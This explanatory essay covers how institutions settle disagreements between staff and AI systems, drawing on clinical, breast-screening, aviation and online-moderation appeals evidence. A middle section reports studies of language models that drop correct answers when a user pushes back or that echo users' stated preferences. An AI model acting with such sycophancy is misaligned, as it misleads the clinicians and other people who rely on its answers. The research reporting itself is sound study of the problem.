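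This rule is quick, and it lets the doctor act on things she can see and the AI can't. The patient also knows who is answerable. But Pozzi and colleagues object that the guidance lets people overrule AI systems "when necessary" and doesn't specify when that is. The doctor has to decide without guidance whether to trust herself or the AI. The bail judges had the same freedom, and most of them used it badly.

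*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may get unnecessary and harmful care. If the doctor overrides it, someone has to document and justify the decision not to take a biopsy, and the patient could come to harm if the AI was right. The article argues that this arrangement shifts responsibility for the AI's safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe. The arrangement also leaves the doctor to settle a dispute in which the doctor is one of the two parties, with no new evidence or outside opinion.

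### Calling in a second doctor

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a "rule of disagreement". The doctor makes a diagnosis before consulting the AI. If the AI's diagnosis contradicts hers, another doctor has to give a second opinion. Otherwise she needs no further opinion, so the hospital saves a colleague's time in most cases.

Kempt and Nagel want a human involved because two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons. One may persuade the other, or both may realise that they need another test. Kempt and Nagel doubt that an AI can do this. In their example, a doctor asks a colleague for a second opinion, and the colleague gives a different diagnosis but dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. However good the colleague's record was, the first doctor shouldn't simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take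 responsibility for it. Kempt and Nagel think an AI that disagrees leaves a doctor in a similar position.

Doctors can now argue with an AI, which was hardly possible in 2021. But Lopez and colleagues found that a clinician's mistaken reasoning can lead a model away from the correct diagnosis, so getting a model to change its answer doesn't necessarily mean the clinician is right. Kempt and Nagel's point about responsibility also still holds, since the AI cannot be accountable to the patient.

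They accept that the rule suits places with enough doctors. Where there are no doctors, they think the need for medical care outweighs the concern about who is responsible for a misdiagnosis, so people there may reasonably use an AI alone.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that a doctor's agreement with the AI needs justifying too. If that meant a second doctor had to review agreements as well, the AI would make diagnosis slower, which they consider a good reason to reject the rule.

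They are right that agreement isn't proof, but errors are usually much rarer among agreements than among disagreements. The 95 percent accurate model in the earlier example is wrong in about one in three of its disagreements with the doctor, but in only one in 172 of their agreements. Even if their errors are as correlated as those Shi and colleagues measured, only about one agreement in 29 is wrong. A hospital can therefore reasonably review every disagreement and only a sample of the agreements, as long as it uses the sample to check that shared errors are rare.

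### Asking what the disagreement is about

Pozzi and colleagues reject all three rules as general policies. Their main example is a 75-year-old who arrives in an emergency department short of breath, with mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding. A scan shows a small clot in one of the lung's smaller arteries (a pulmonary embolism).

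An imaginary AI that performs about as well as doctors recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a patient with a small embolism. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. As many as 30 percent of people with an untreated embolism die, but one this small may not need treatment, and blood thinners are risky for someone prone to bleeding. The clinical guidelines don't settle the matter.

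If Parker simply follows the AI, she ignores what she has learned from examining and talking to the patient. If she simply overrules it, she loses the benefit of its comparison with many similar patients. Asking a second doctor takes time, and that doctor might recommend a third treatment. Pozzi and colleagues would first ask what kind of disagreement this is. They do not say who should settle each kind, but their distinctions suggest some candidates:

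| Subject of the disagreement | In this case | Who might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The AI has the scan and perhaps the record, while Parker has also examined the patient | Someone who can check the facts or order another test |
| Risk | Both know about the clot and the earlier bleeding, but weigh them differently | A specialist in treating clots |
| Values | The patient is worried about bleeding on blood thinners | The patient, with a doctor's advice |

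In the German survey, 30.5 percent of participants agreed that the patient should choose when the doctor and the algorithm disagree about treatment. Letting the patient choose makes sense when the disagreement is about values, but a patient can't settle a factual question, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a clot.

Parker might also decide on a shorter course of blood thinners, which Pozzi and colleagues regard as a productive use of the disagreement. It could be productive if the AI's recommendation drew her attention to a risk she had underestimated. But a compromise isn't safer just because it lies between two opinions. If the patient needs no drug, the short course adds a risk of bleeding without any benefit, and if the patient needs the full course, it may be too little.

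The objection that treatment has to be prompt and a second opinion could delay it also seems weak in this case. The patient is stable and Parker was planning to wait and watch anyway, so she could telephone a colleague in the meantime.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not have one standard protocol for every disagreement. That is sensible if it means neither the doctor nor the AI should always win. But a hospital still has to say who decides when discussion ends without agreement, or the default takes effect. Different kinds of disagreement may also be hard to tell apart. Parker can't tell from the words "full dose" whether the AI gave the earlier bleeding little weight or never had that information, so she needs to see what went into the recommendation.

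### A test on 50,000 women

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to Kempt and Nagel's rule. The researchers took old mammograms from 50,000 women at two NHS screening centres in London and excluded about 9 percent, mostly because the AI could not read them. Two people had originally read each of the remaining 45,602. The researchers compared this arrangement with one in which a Google AI replaced the second reader.

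The researchers then gave 22 readers, working in pairs, the 8,732 arbitrations that the two arrangements required. At the first centre, only disagreements went to arbitration. At the second, every proposed recall did, even if both readers had agreed on it. The pairs looked at the images before seeing the earlier opinions or the AI's marks. Their decisions affected no patients, and the researchers already knew which women had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

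In this table, "before" means that a woman counts as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her. The first three rows show the share of women with cancer whom each arrangement would have recalled.

| | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before arbitration | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
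| Cancers found between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The first figure is 100 percent by definition, because the first row contains only cancers that the original screening found. After arbitration, the two arrangements performed about equally well. Arbitration raised specificity in the AI arrangement from 88.2 to 96.8 percent, sparing many healthy women further tests.

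Arbitration also removed most of the AI's apparent advantage. Before arbitration, the person and the AI together would have recalled 44 of the 136 women whose cancer was found between screenings, about twice as many as two people would have. After arbitration, they would have recalled only 12, compared with 8 for two people.

With the AI, arbitrations rose by 142 percent at the first centre, from 891 to 2,158, and by 22 percent at the second, from 2,558 to 3,125. The second centre's increase was smaller partly because it already arbitrated every recall. But the AI also halved ordinary readings. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36 percent at the first centre and 44 percent at the second, assuming that an arbitration takes about five times as long as a single reading. Applying that assumption to their counts gives a saving closer to a third at both. Either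 way, the rule of disagreement saved a lot of work here, largely because nobody had to review the thousands of cases in which neither the first reader nor the AI flagged a problem.

### Why an overruled recall may not be a mistake

The pairs overruled 93 AI recalls of women who turned out to have cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, another 28 were found before the next screening, and the next screening found the other 52. For many of these 93 decisions, it is hard to say whether the pair made an error.

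One difficulty is that the AI had often marked the wrong place. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the women:

| What the AI marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other area | 20 |
| One cancer, but not another in the same woman | 4 |
| Only places without cancer | 36 |

For the 36 women in the last row, a pair that looked at the marked area and dismissed it as harmless tissue had judged the mark correctly. If the pair had recalled the woman, doctors might have examined that area and still missed the cancer. Scoring the AI by woman counts these recalls as successes, while scoring it by location doesn't. For cancers found between screenings, the AI's sensitivity was 27 percent by woman and 16 percent by location.

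Hindsight is another difficulty, because the experts who marked the cancers' positions on the old images knew that the women had cancer. A faint patch looks more suspicious to someone who knows what it became, and some of these cancers appeared up to three years later. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, some of the overrulings may have been normatively wrong, because the woman had cancer, but epistemically right, because the evidence the pair had didn't justify a recall.

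The pairs also correctly overruled 2,307 AI recalls of women without cancer. About 4 percent of the roughly 2,400 overruled recalls were of women with cancer, compared with 20 percent of the recalls that remained after arbitration. Upholding every AI recall would have more than doubled the number of women recalled.

Some of the 93 still look like mistakes. The 13 cancers are the clearest cases, because doctors did find them after the original screening. The 24 cases in which the AI marked only the cancer are also good candidates. Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons why pairs dismissed correct recalls. About three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all women whose cases went to arbitration under the AI arrangement. The AI did not analyse earlier images, so a pair that saw no change since the last screening may have felt safe dismissing its mark.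 The AI's false marks may also have distracted the pairs. They averaged 1.27 per woman in the 93 cases, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer.

These cases may need more options than recalling a woman or sending her home for three years. When the pair overruled an AI recall, the woman was more than twice as likely to have cancer within 39 months as the average woman in the study. Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up or additional imaging for certain groups. Unlike Parker's shorter course of blood thinners, an earlier mammogram would give the doctors new evidence.

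### Adding the AI to two human readers

Two other studies kept both human readers and used the AI to find cases they might have missed. Unlike Warren and colleagues' study, both followed women through screening as it happened, so doctors carried out further tests on the women the panels recalled.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report the GEMINI study of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. Two people read each mammogram in the usual way without seeing the AI's opinion. If the AI wanted to recall a woman and the ordinary process did not, two or three readers looked at her images again. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women in the German programme. There, a case went to a consensus meeting of two readers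 and a programme director if either human reader or the AI found it suspicious.

| What the AI added | GEMINI | Lehnen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1,345 | 861 |
| Recalls | 55 | 149 |
| Cancers found | 11 | 10 |
| Reviews per extra cancer | 122 | 86 |
| Recalls per extra cancer | 5 | 15 |

Both arrangements found roughly a tenth more cancers. The Scottish GEMINI panels recalled only 4 percent of the women the AI had added, while the German meetings recalled about 17 percent. They therefore sent far fewer healthy women for tests per cancer found, but they may also have dismissed more cancers. Nobody can tell yet, because the three-year follow-up isn't complete. The panels' most common reason for dismissing a flag was that the image hadn't changed noticeably since the last mammogram, which might also explain some of the 93 overrulings in London.

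A review doesn't have to take long. In GEMINI, 63 percent of the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less, and about 90 percent took no more than a minute. Three of the 11 cancers were found in reviews that took 30 seconds or less. Arbitration panels working without the AI's opinion had already considered four of the 11 cases and decided not to recall the women. Asking people to look again at a specific marked area therefore caught some errors that human arbitration had missed.

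De Vries and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company that made the AI, also simulated a way to free up time for the extra reviews. The AI would replace the second reader when it and the first reader agreed that a woman didn't need a recall, and people would still review the cases that only the AI had flagged. The number of readings would fall by 31 percent if one person did each extra review, but by only 19 percent if three did. A hospital choosing a panel over a single reviewer should therefore check that the panel improves decisions enough to justify the extra time.

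In the German study, the AI could send a woman to the meeting but could not overrule a human reader's concern. This limit was useful because the AI missed 13 cancers that people found, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. By contrast, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found had features associated with slower growth. Lehnen and colleagues calculated that replacing one human reader with the AI would have cut recalls from 838 to 704 but missed about five of the 115 cancers.

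A rule could favour the AI for the kinds of cancer it reads better, but the evidence conflicts on whether these include small cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which an AI and human readers had differed. Those the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 for those that people missed. But the AI in the German study found 92 percent of the smallest invasive tumours, while the average human reader found 72 percent. The two studies used different AI systems and selected their cases differently, so a screening centre would have to test its own system before writing such a rule.

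### When nobody has time to arbitrate

A mammogram can wait a few days for another reader, but some decisions can't. The Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI, allows for this by asking for a human to make important final decisions "where time and circumstance permit". The aviation industry has had to decide what people should do when a decision can't wait.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the danger late and told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, the planes' collision-avoidance systems, which exchange signals to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, issued instructions for the passenger jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo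 crew followed the system, so both planes descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

The rules at the time were not clear enough about which instruction pilots should obey. International rules now require them to follow the collision-avoidance system even if the controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is following the system, the controller must not try to change the plane's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

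The case for this rule rests on coordination as well as accuracy. The controller's plan could have worked if the cargo plane had stayed level, and the system's could have worked if the passenger jet had climbed, but the crews died because they acted on different plans. When two people have to act together and can't confer, they need to know in advance which instruction both will follow. The controller also couldn't see what the systems had told the crews, so he couldn't notice the contradiction in time.

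A hospital shouldn't copy the rule unless the same reasons apply there. The collision-avoidance system follows programmed logic for one narrow task and tells pilots exactly what to do, whereas a sepsis alert only predicts an illness. The staff around one bed can also talk to each other, and a doctor can give them all the same instruction.

The pilots' exception may be the most useful part for a hospital to borrow. A nurse could start the treatment an alert calls for unless the patient had a condition on a short list of dangers, such as kidney failure. In that case, the nurse would withhold the treatment and call a doctor at once. Under that rule, Hart could have withheld the fluids because of the dialysis catheter without first winning an argument about whether the woman had sepsis. The list will miss some dangers, so nurses should also be able to withhold treatment for a reason not on it,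 as long as they call for help immediately.

Obeying a machine's instruction does less harm in some cases than in others. In 2015, the safety system on the Smiler, a rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, stopped a train because an empty carriage had stalled further along the track. Staff who didn't know about the carriage overrode the system, and the crash seriously injured five people. Pozzi and colleagues use this as a warning against giving people the final decision. Obeying the system would only have kept the passengers waiting, so staff should have needed very good evidence to restart the ride. But stopping can also do harm, as when the drug alert that Strom and colleagues tested delayed treatment that four patients needed.

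### When the machine should win by rule

Whether to wait for a reviewer depends on how much better her decisions are than the model's and how much harm the delay does. In the earlier example with a 99 percent accurate model, following the model in all 1,080 disagreements leaves 90 errors. A reviewer who is right in 95 percent of them leaves 54, so waiting for her prevents 36 errors. If the delay harms more than 36 of those patients, or about one in 30, as much as a wrong answer would, the hospital does better by following the model immediately. With the 95 percent accurate model and a reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time, the threshold is 170 of 1,400 patients, or about one in eight.

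If nobody else is available to settle the dispute, the institution has to choose between the model's recommendation and the judgment of the person who disagrees with it. It should follow the model if doing so causes less harm overall in disagreements of that kind. A hospital that hasn't measured this on its own patients has little basis for telling a nurse to ignore what she can see.

A fixed rule that the AI system's recommendation prevails is most defensible when the task is narrow and well tested, staff rarely have important information that the system lacks, and either waiting is dangerous or people have to coordinate their actions. The institution should still write down the exceptions and have someone review disputed cases after the recommendation has been followed. Without that review, a hospital wouldn't find out that a software update or a change in its patients had made the rule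 unsafe.

Few disputes in a welfare office meet these conditions. The office can usually wait before stopping a payment, and the claimant may know relevant facts that aren't on file. If the system's recommendation always stands, an officer's involvement also becomes a formality, and the decision may count as solely automated under Article 22.

Breast screening isn't urgent enough to need such a rule either, but a limited one might save work. Warren and colleagues mention sending women straight for further tests, without arbitration, when the AI is very confident. The AI's recommendation would then prevail only in some disputes, and only to give a woman more tests. A screening centre could first test this on old mammograms by counting how many of the AI's most confident recalls its panels had overruled, and how many of those women turned out to have cancer in the place the AI had marked.

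## Asking the AI again, or asking another AI

When a language model has read a patient's notes and made a recommendation, a nurse can type "Are you sure?" and get a reply within seconds, which she can't do with a sepsis alert that is only a score. She can also give the case to a different model. Both are much quicker than finding a doctor, so staff will probably try them whether or not the hospital has a rule about it.

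### What the reply is worth

The reply is useful only if the model withdraws its answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right. In the earlier example, a 95 percent accurate model is wrong in 450 of its 1,400 disagreements with staff, or 32 percent. Suppose it withdraws 46 percent of its answers in those disagreements, whether they were right or wrong. Then 32 percent of the withdrawn answers are wrong, so the nurse learns nothing by asking. If it instead withdraws 80 percent of its wrong answers and 30 percent of its right ones, 56 percent of the withdrawn answers are wrong, compared with 12 percent of those it keeps.

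In the FlipFlop experiment, described in *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban and colleagues challenged the answers of ten language models on seven classification tasks. The models changed their answers 46 percent of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percent.

A model can also give too much weight to its first answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it the answer and accuracy of a second model, which they had invented. When the second model's answer contradicted Gemma's, Gemma switched 85 percent of the time if it couldn't see its own first answer, but only 39 percent of the time if it could.

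Gemma also gave contrary advice about 2.6 times as much weight as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched even if the advice supposedly came from a model that was right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, unless it had started out more than about 77 percent confident. In a chat window, the earlier answer makes the model less likely to switch and the user's disagreement makes it more likely to, for reasons unrelated to the patient.

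### What newer models do

Recent models resist pressure much better on questions they can check. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, each from a different developer, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model answered a question, and then a scripted user pushed a different answer three times. When the question had a correct answer, the user always pushed a wrong one.

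| Type of question | Model ended up adopting the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Facts that one lookup can check | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where refuting the user takes 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Personal choices with no right answer | 77.0% |

On the hardest puzzles, models gave way in 3.5 percent of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5 percent when they couldn't. When the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna again at maximum reasoning, neither adopted a wrong answer in any of almost 1,200 conversations about puzzles and equations. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than repeating the answer.

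When one of these models backs down on a hard question, it probably couldn't work out the answer in the first place. That is a reason to get the case reviewed, but it doesn't show that the nurse is right. The experiment also can't show how often the models accept a correct objection, because a model that never changed its answer would have got a perfect score.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) also tested wrong answers, using smaller and older open models and short factual questions. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave 81 answers that were still wrong after the question was repeated once. Repeating the question up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Telling the model the correct answer corrected 75 to 95 percent, depending on the wording. But telling it a plausible wrong answer also displaced many correct ones, and saying "I think that's wrong" unsettled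 correct answers while correcting few errors.

Offering the model a way to abstain didn't help much either. It abstained on 94 percent of the persistent errors, but also on 62 percent of the answers it had got right and kept.

### Separating a new fact from pressure

Hart's objection mentioned the dialysis catheter, which would have justified a change in the recommendation if the model didn't already have this information. To find out whether the fact or the objection changed the answer, staff can start a new conversation that mentions the catheter but not anyone's opinion of the fluids. Yang and colleagues also advise users to ask without stating the answer they prefer, and to use maximum reasoning for problems that are hard to check.

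A hospital could also ask the model the question twice, saying once that a colleague opposes the fluids and once that a colleague wants them. If the model agrees with the colleague both times, its agreement is no evidence that either view is right. If it gives the same answer both times, the colleague's view didn't sway it, but the answer may still be wrong, just as some errors in Tran's experiment persisted in a new chat.

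Asking an AI the same question many times adds less information than it seems to. Under a standard formula, n answers with an average correlation of ρ are worth about n / (1 + (n−1)ρ) independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between answers from the same model. Five answers are worth about 1.6 independent ones at the lowest of these correlations and 1.02 at the highest.

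### How often different models make the same mistake

Even a model from another company often makes the same mistakes as the first one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who were both wrong would probably also agree more than 33 percent of the time. The more worrying result is that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

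Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two AI responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their errors overlapped much less with those of small open models, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A hospital that picks a second AI because it is different may therefore get a less accurate one.

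Taking a vote among AI models doesn't reliably identify the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so on about 14 percent of questions the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given.

A human second opinion may be less likely than a second AI's to repeat the first AI's errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

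### What shared errors do to a second AI opinion

Suppose the hospital sends the 1,400 disagreements between the nurse and the 95 percent accurate model to a second, equally accurate AI. The nurse is right 90 percent of the time, and her errors are independent of both AIs' errors. The table compares two AIs whose errors are independent with two whose errors have the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured.

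| | Independent AIs | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Second AI backs the first | 925 cases | 1,191 cases |
| First AI is wrong in those | 2% | 22% |
| Second AI backs the nurse | 475 cases | 209 cases |
| First AI is wrong in those | 90% | 90% |

If the second AI agrees with the first, the chance that the first is wrong falls from 32 percent to 2 percent when their errors are independent, but only to 22 percent when they share errors. If the second AI agrees with the nurse, the nurse has a 90 percent chance of being right in either case, because two equally accurate AIs that disagree cancel each other out and leave only the nurse's own accuracy.

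Always following the second AI would leave the hospital with 120 errors in 10,000 cases if the AIs were independent and 333 if they weren't. Even 333 is a third fewer than the 500 it gets by always following the first AI, but in that case the hospital would reject 262 of the nurse's 450 correct objections. The overlap could also be larger than 0.56, because Hossain and colleagues didn't test medical decisions, and two AIs that read the same record will both miss a catheter that nobody entered.

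A sensible rule would therefore let the nurse pause the treatment until a doctor comes if the second AI agrees with her. Her dispute should still go to a person if the second AI agrees with the first.

### Whether second opinions make people more accurate

Even a good second opinion helps only if people use it well. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three randomised experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. In the first, with 428 people, participants who also saw another person's opinion accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy didn't change significantly.

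In the second experiment, some participants were told that the extra opinion came from another AI. This made no clear difference to how they used it, and accuracy fell in two of the four groups that got second opinions. In the third, participants could request a second opinion. Those who did accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who choose to ask may also differ from those who don't.

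Some of these second opinions were poor. The researchers deliberately included people who had agreed with the AI on only about 30 percent of the reviews, and who could therefore have been right on at most 55 percent. So the experiments are better evidence of how people react to disagreement than of what a competent second adviser could add.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five simple AI models, each right 70 percent of the time. Three advisers led to better decisions than one on two of the three tasks. When people predicted someone's income, for example, accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent. Five advisers gave no significant improvement over one on any task.

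Agreement among the advisers was very persuasive. On the income task with three advisers, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21 percent of the time when all three AIs were wrong, and 60 percent when one of the three dissented from the wrong majority. But dissent also made people less likely to accept correct advice. They switched to a correct answer 90 percent of the time when the AIs were unanimous and 46 percent when the AIs were split. People in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues also followed the advice more when its parts agreed.

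### An AI that argues the other side

Results are better when people hear a case for each answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after talking to AI advisers. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued one side, which was the correct side about half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after the debates, but went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after a single adviser.

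When people started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, about half of them ended up wrong. A hospital takes this risk if it lets a chatbot defend its own recommendation to the reviewer, although a recommendation at work should be right more than half the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger gain on unfamiliar scientific topics. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser again produced no improvement. But each question had two possible answers, so even after reading a debate, people did only a little better than guessing.

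Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gave mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Letting several AIs discuss the answer didn't reliably help. In panels of similar AI judges, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people. Those judges were right 78.5 percent of the time. A hospital would have to test its own AI judge before relying on it, because it can't predict the judge's accuracy from the published results.

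### Jobs for the AI in a dispute

An AI can save a reviewer a lot of time by searching the record. In Hart's case, it could have listed every entry about the woman's kidneys, heart and recent dialysis, with a link to each original note. The reviewer should open those notes, because a summary can leave out the entry that matters. The AI shouldn't decide the case from whatever it finds. In Tran's experiments, adding a retrieved sentence that didn't contain the answer overturned up to 70 percent of a model's correct answers.

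The AI can also write the strongest case for each side. It should write the two cases in separate conversations, so that it isn't defending an answer it has already given. Both should draw on the same evidence and be about the same length. As with other explanations, the reviewer should see them only after recording her own judgement.

The third job is finding similar disputes. A benefits officer who challenges a fraud flag because a claimant's hours vary could see how the office settled the last ten cases like it. The search should return disputes that staff lost as well as ones they won, and link to the reasons for each decision. Earlier reviewers may have been wrong, so a run of rejected objections doesn't prove the flag is right.

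None of these uses requires the AI to settle the dispute. An institution shouldn't close a dispute just because the model repeated its answer or another model agreed, or overturn a recommendation just because the model apologised. Someone should have to point to evidence that justifies the decision and is convincing without the AI's opinion.

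## Content moderation appeals as a dispute procedure at scale

Online platforms in the EU receive tens of millions of complaints a year about their moderation decisions, many of them made by software alone. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out how platforms must handle these complaints and requires platforms to publish the results. Although these complaints are appeals, staff disputes go through similar steps, and the platforms' figures cover far more cases than any study of staff overrides.

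### One removed video

Suppose a shopkeeper in Lyon posts a video of kitchen knives on TikTok, and software removes it under the platform's rule on restricted goods. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires TikTok to send her a statement of reasons. The statement must name the rule and the facts TikTok relied on, disclose any use of automation, and explain how she can challenge the removal.

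Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to TikTok, online and free of charge. If her complaint gives sufficient grounds to think the video broke no rule, TikTok must restore it without undue delay. Either way, TikTok must give her a reasoned decision, made under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Unlike the GDPR's right to contest, this right applies even if a person was involved in the original decision. The wording still seems to let software do much of the review, as long as staff supervise it.

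An appeal is more useful if the user can add something the platform didn't know. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals did not let users explain themselves or supply evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied breaking the law. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises to simplify reporting and appeals legally binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

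If TikTok refuses to restore the video, Article 21 lets the shopkeeper choose a certified outside body to review the decision. She can also go to that body without first complaining to TikTok, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. One such body is Appeals Centre Europe, whose reviewers are in Dublin. Tech Policy Press (2025) reports that the centre started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, a review body that Meta created and funded.

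The Centre asks TikTok for the video and judges whether the removal was consistent with TikTok's own rules, taking human rights into account. The law allows 90 days for a decision, or 180 for very complex disputes. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, decisions took 65 days on average, and the Centre disagreed with 65 of the 100 removals it examined under rules on restricted goods. TikTok must engage with the Centre in good faith but does not have to follow its decisions, and the shopkeeper can still go to court.

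### How often platforms reverse themselves

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99 percent of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms, and the rest dealt with content reported as illegal.

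Platforms published their first reports in a common format in February 2026. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, used them to calculate that the largest platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6 percent at YouTube, 46.2 percent at TikTok and 93.5 percent at the shopping site SHEIN. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without giving their outcomes.

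Very few people went further. Outside bodies received 14,989 disputes in those six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 disputes these bodies decided, 85.5 percent went against the platform. This sounds damning, but the total may include many cases in which nobody examined the content. Appeals Centre Europe's decisions from April 2025 to March 2026 show how much difference this can make:

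| Decision | Number |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 |
| Disagreed after seeing the content | 1,714 |
| Ruled for the user because the platform didn't send the content | 7,378 |

The Centre disagreed with platforms in 59 percent of the cases it could examine. Platforms lost 88 percent of all cases, including those the Centre couldn't examine.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports that the Centre received 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026 and disagreed with platforms in 74 percent of those it could examine. The rise from 59 percent doesn't necessarily mean that moderation got worse. From April 2026, fraud and scams produced more eligible disputes than any other subject, and in a small early sample the Centre disagreed with 80 percent of decisions to leave suspected scams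 online.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, although Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a self-graded error rate. An error rate covers all decisions, including the unappealed ones that a reversal rate leaves out.

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 200 of the removals are wrong, an error rate of 2 percent. Of the 200 people affected, 90 appeal, and so do 210 of the 9,800 people whose posts were correctly removed, perhaps because they dislike the rule or hope for a lenient reviewer. A reviewer who never makes a mistake reverses 90 of the 300 appealed decisions, or 30 percent, while the other 110 wrong removals stand because no one appealed them.

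The reversal rate also changes when different people appeal:

| | Wrong removals | Appeals against wrong removals | Appeals against right removals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | 90 | 210 | 30% |
| Appealing becomes harder | 200 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Appealing becomes easier | 200 | 150 | 850 | 15% |
| The software makes twice as many errors | 400 | 180 | 206 | 47% |

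Making appeals harder raises the reversal rate to 80 percent but corrects only 40 errors, while making them easier halves the original rate but corrects 150. A low reversal rate like YouTube's could therefore mean that its moderation is accurate, that many people file hopeless appeals, or that its reviewers are too strict.

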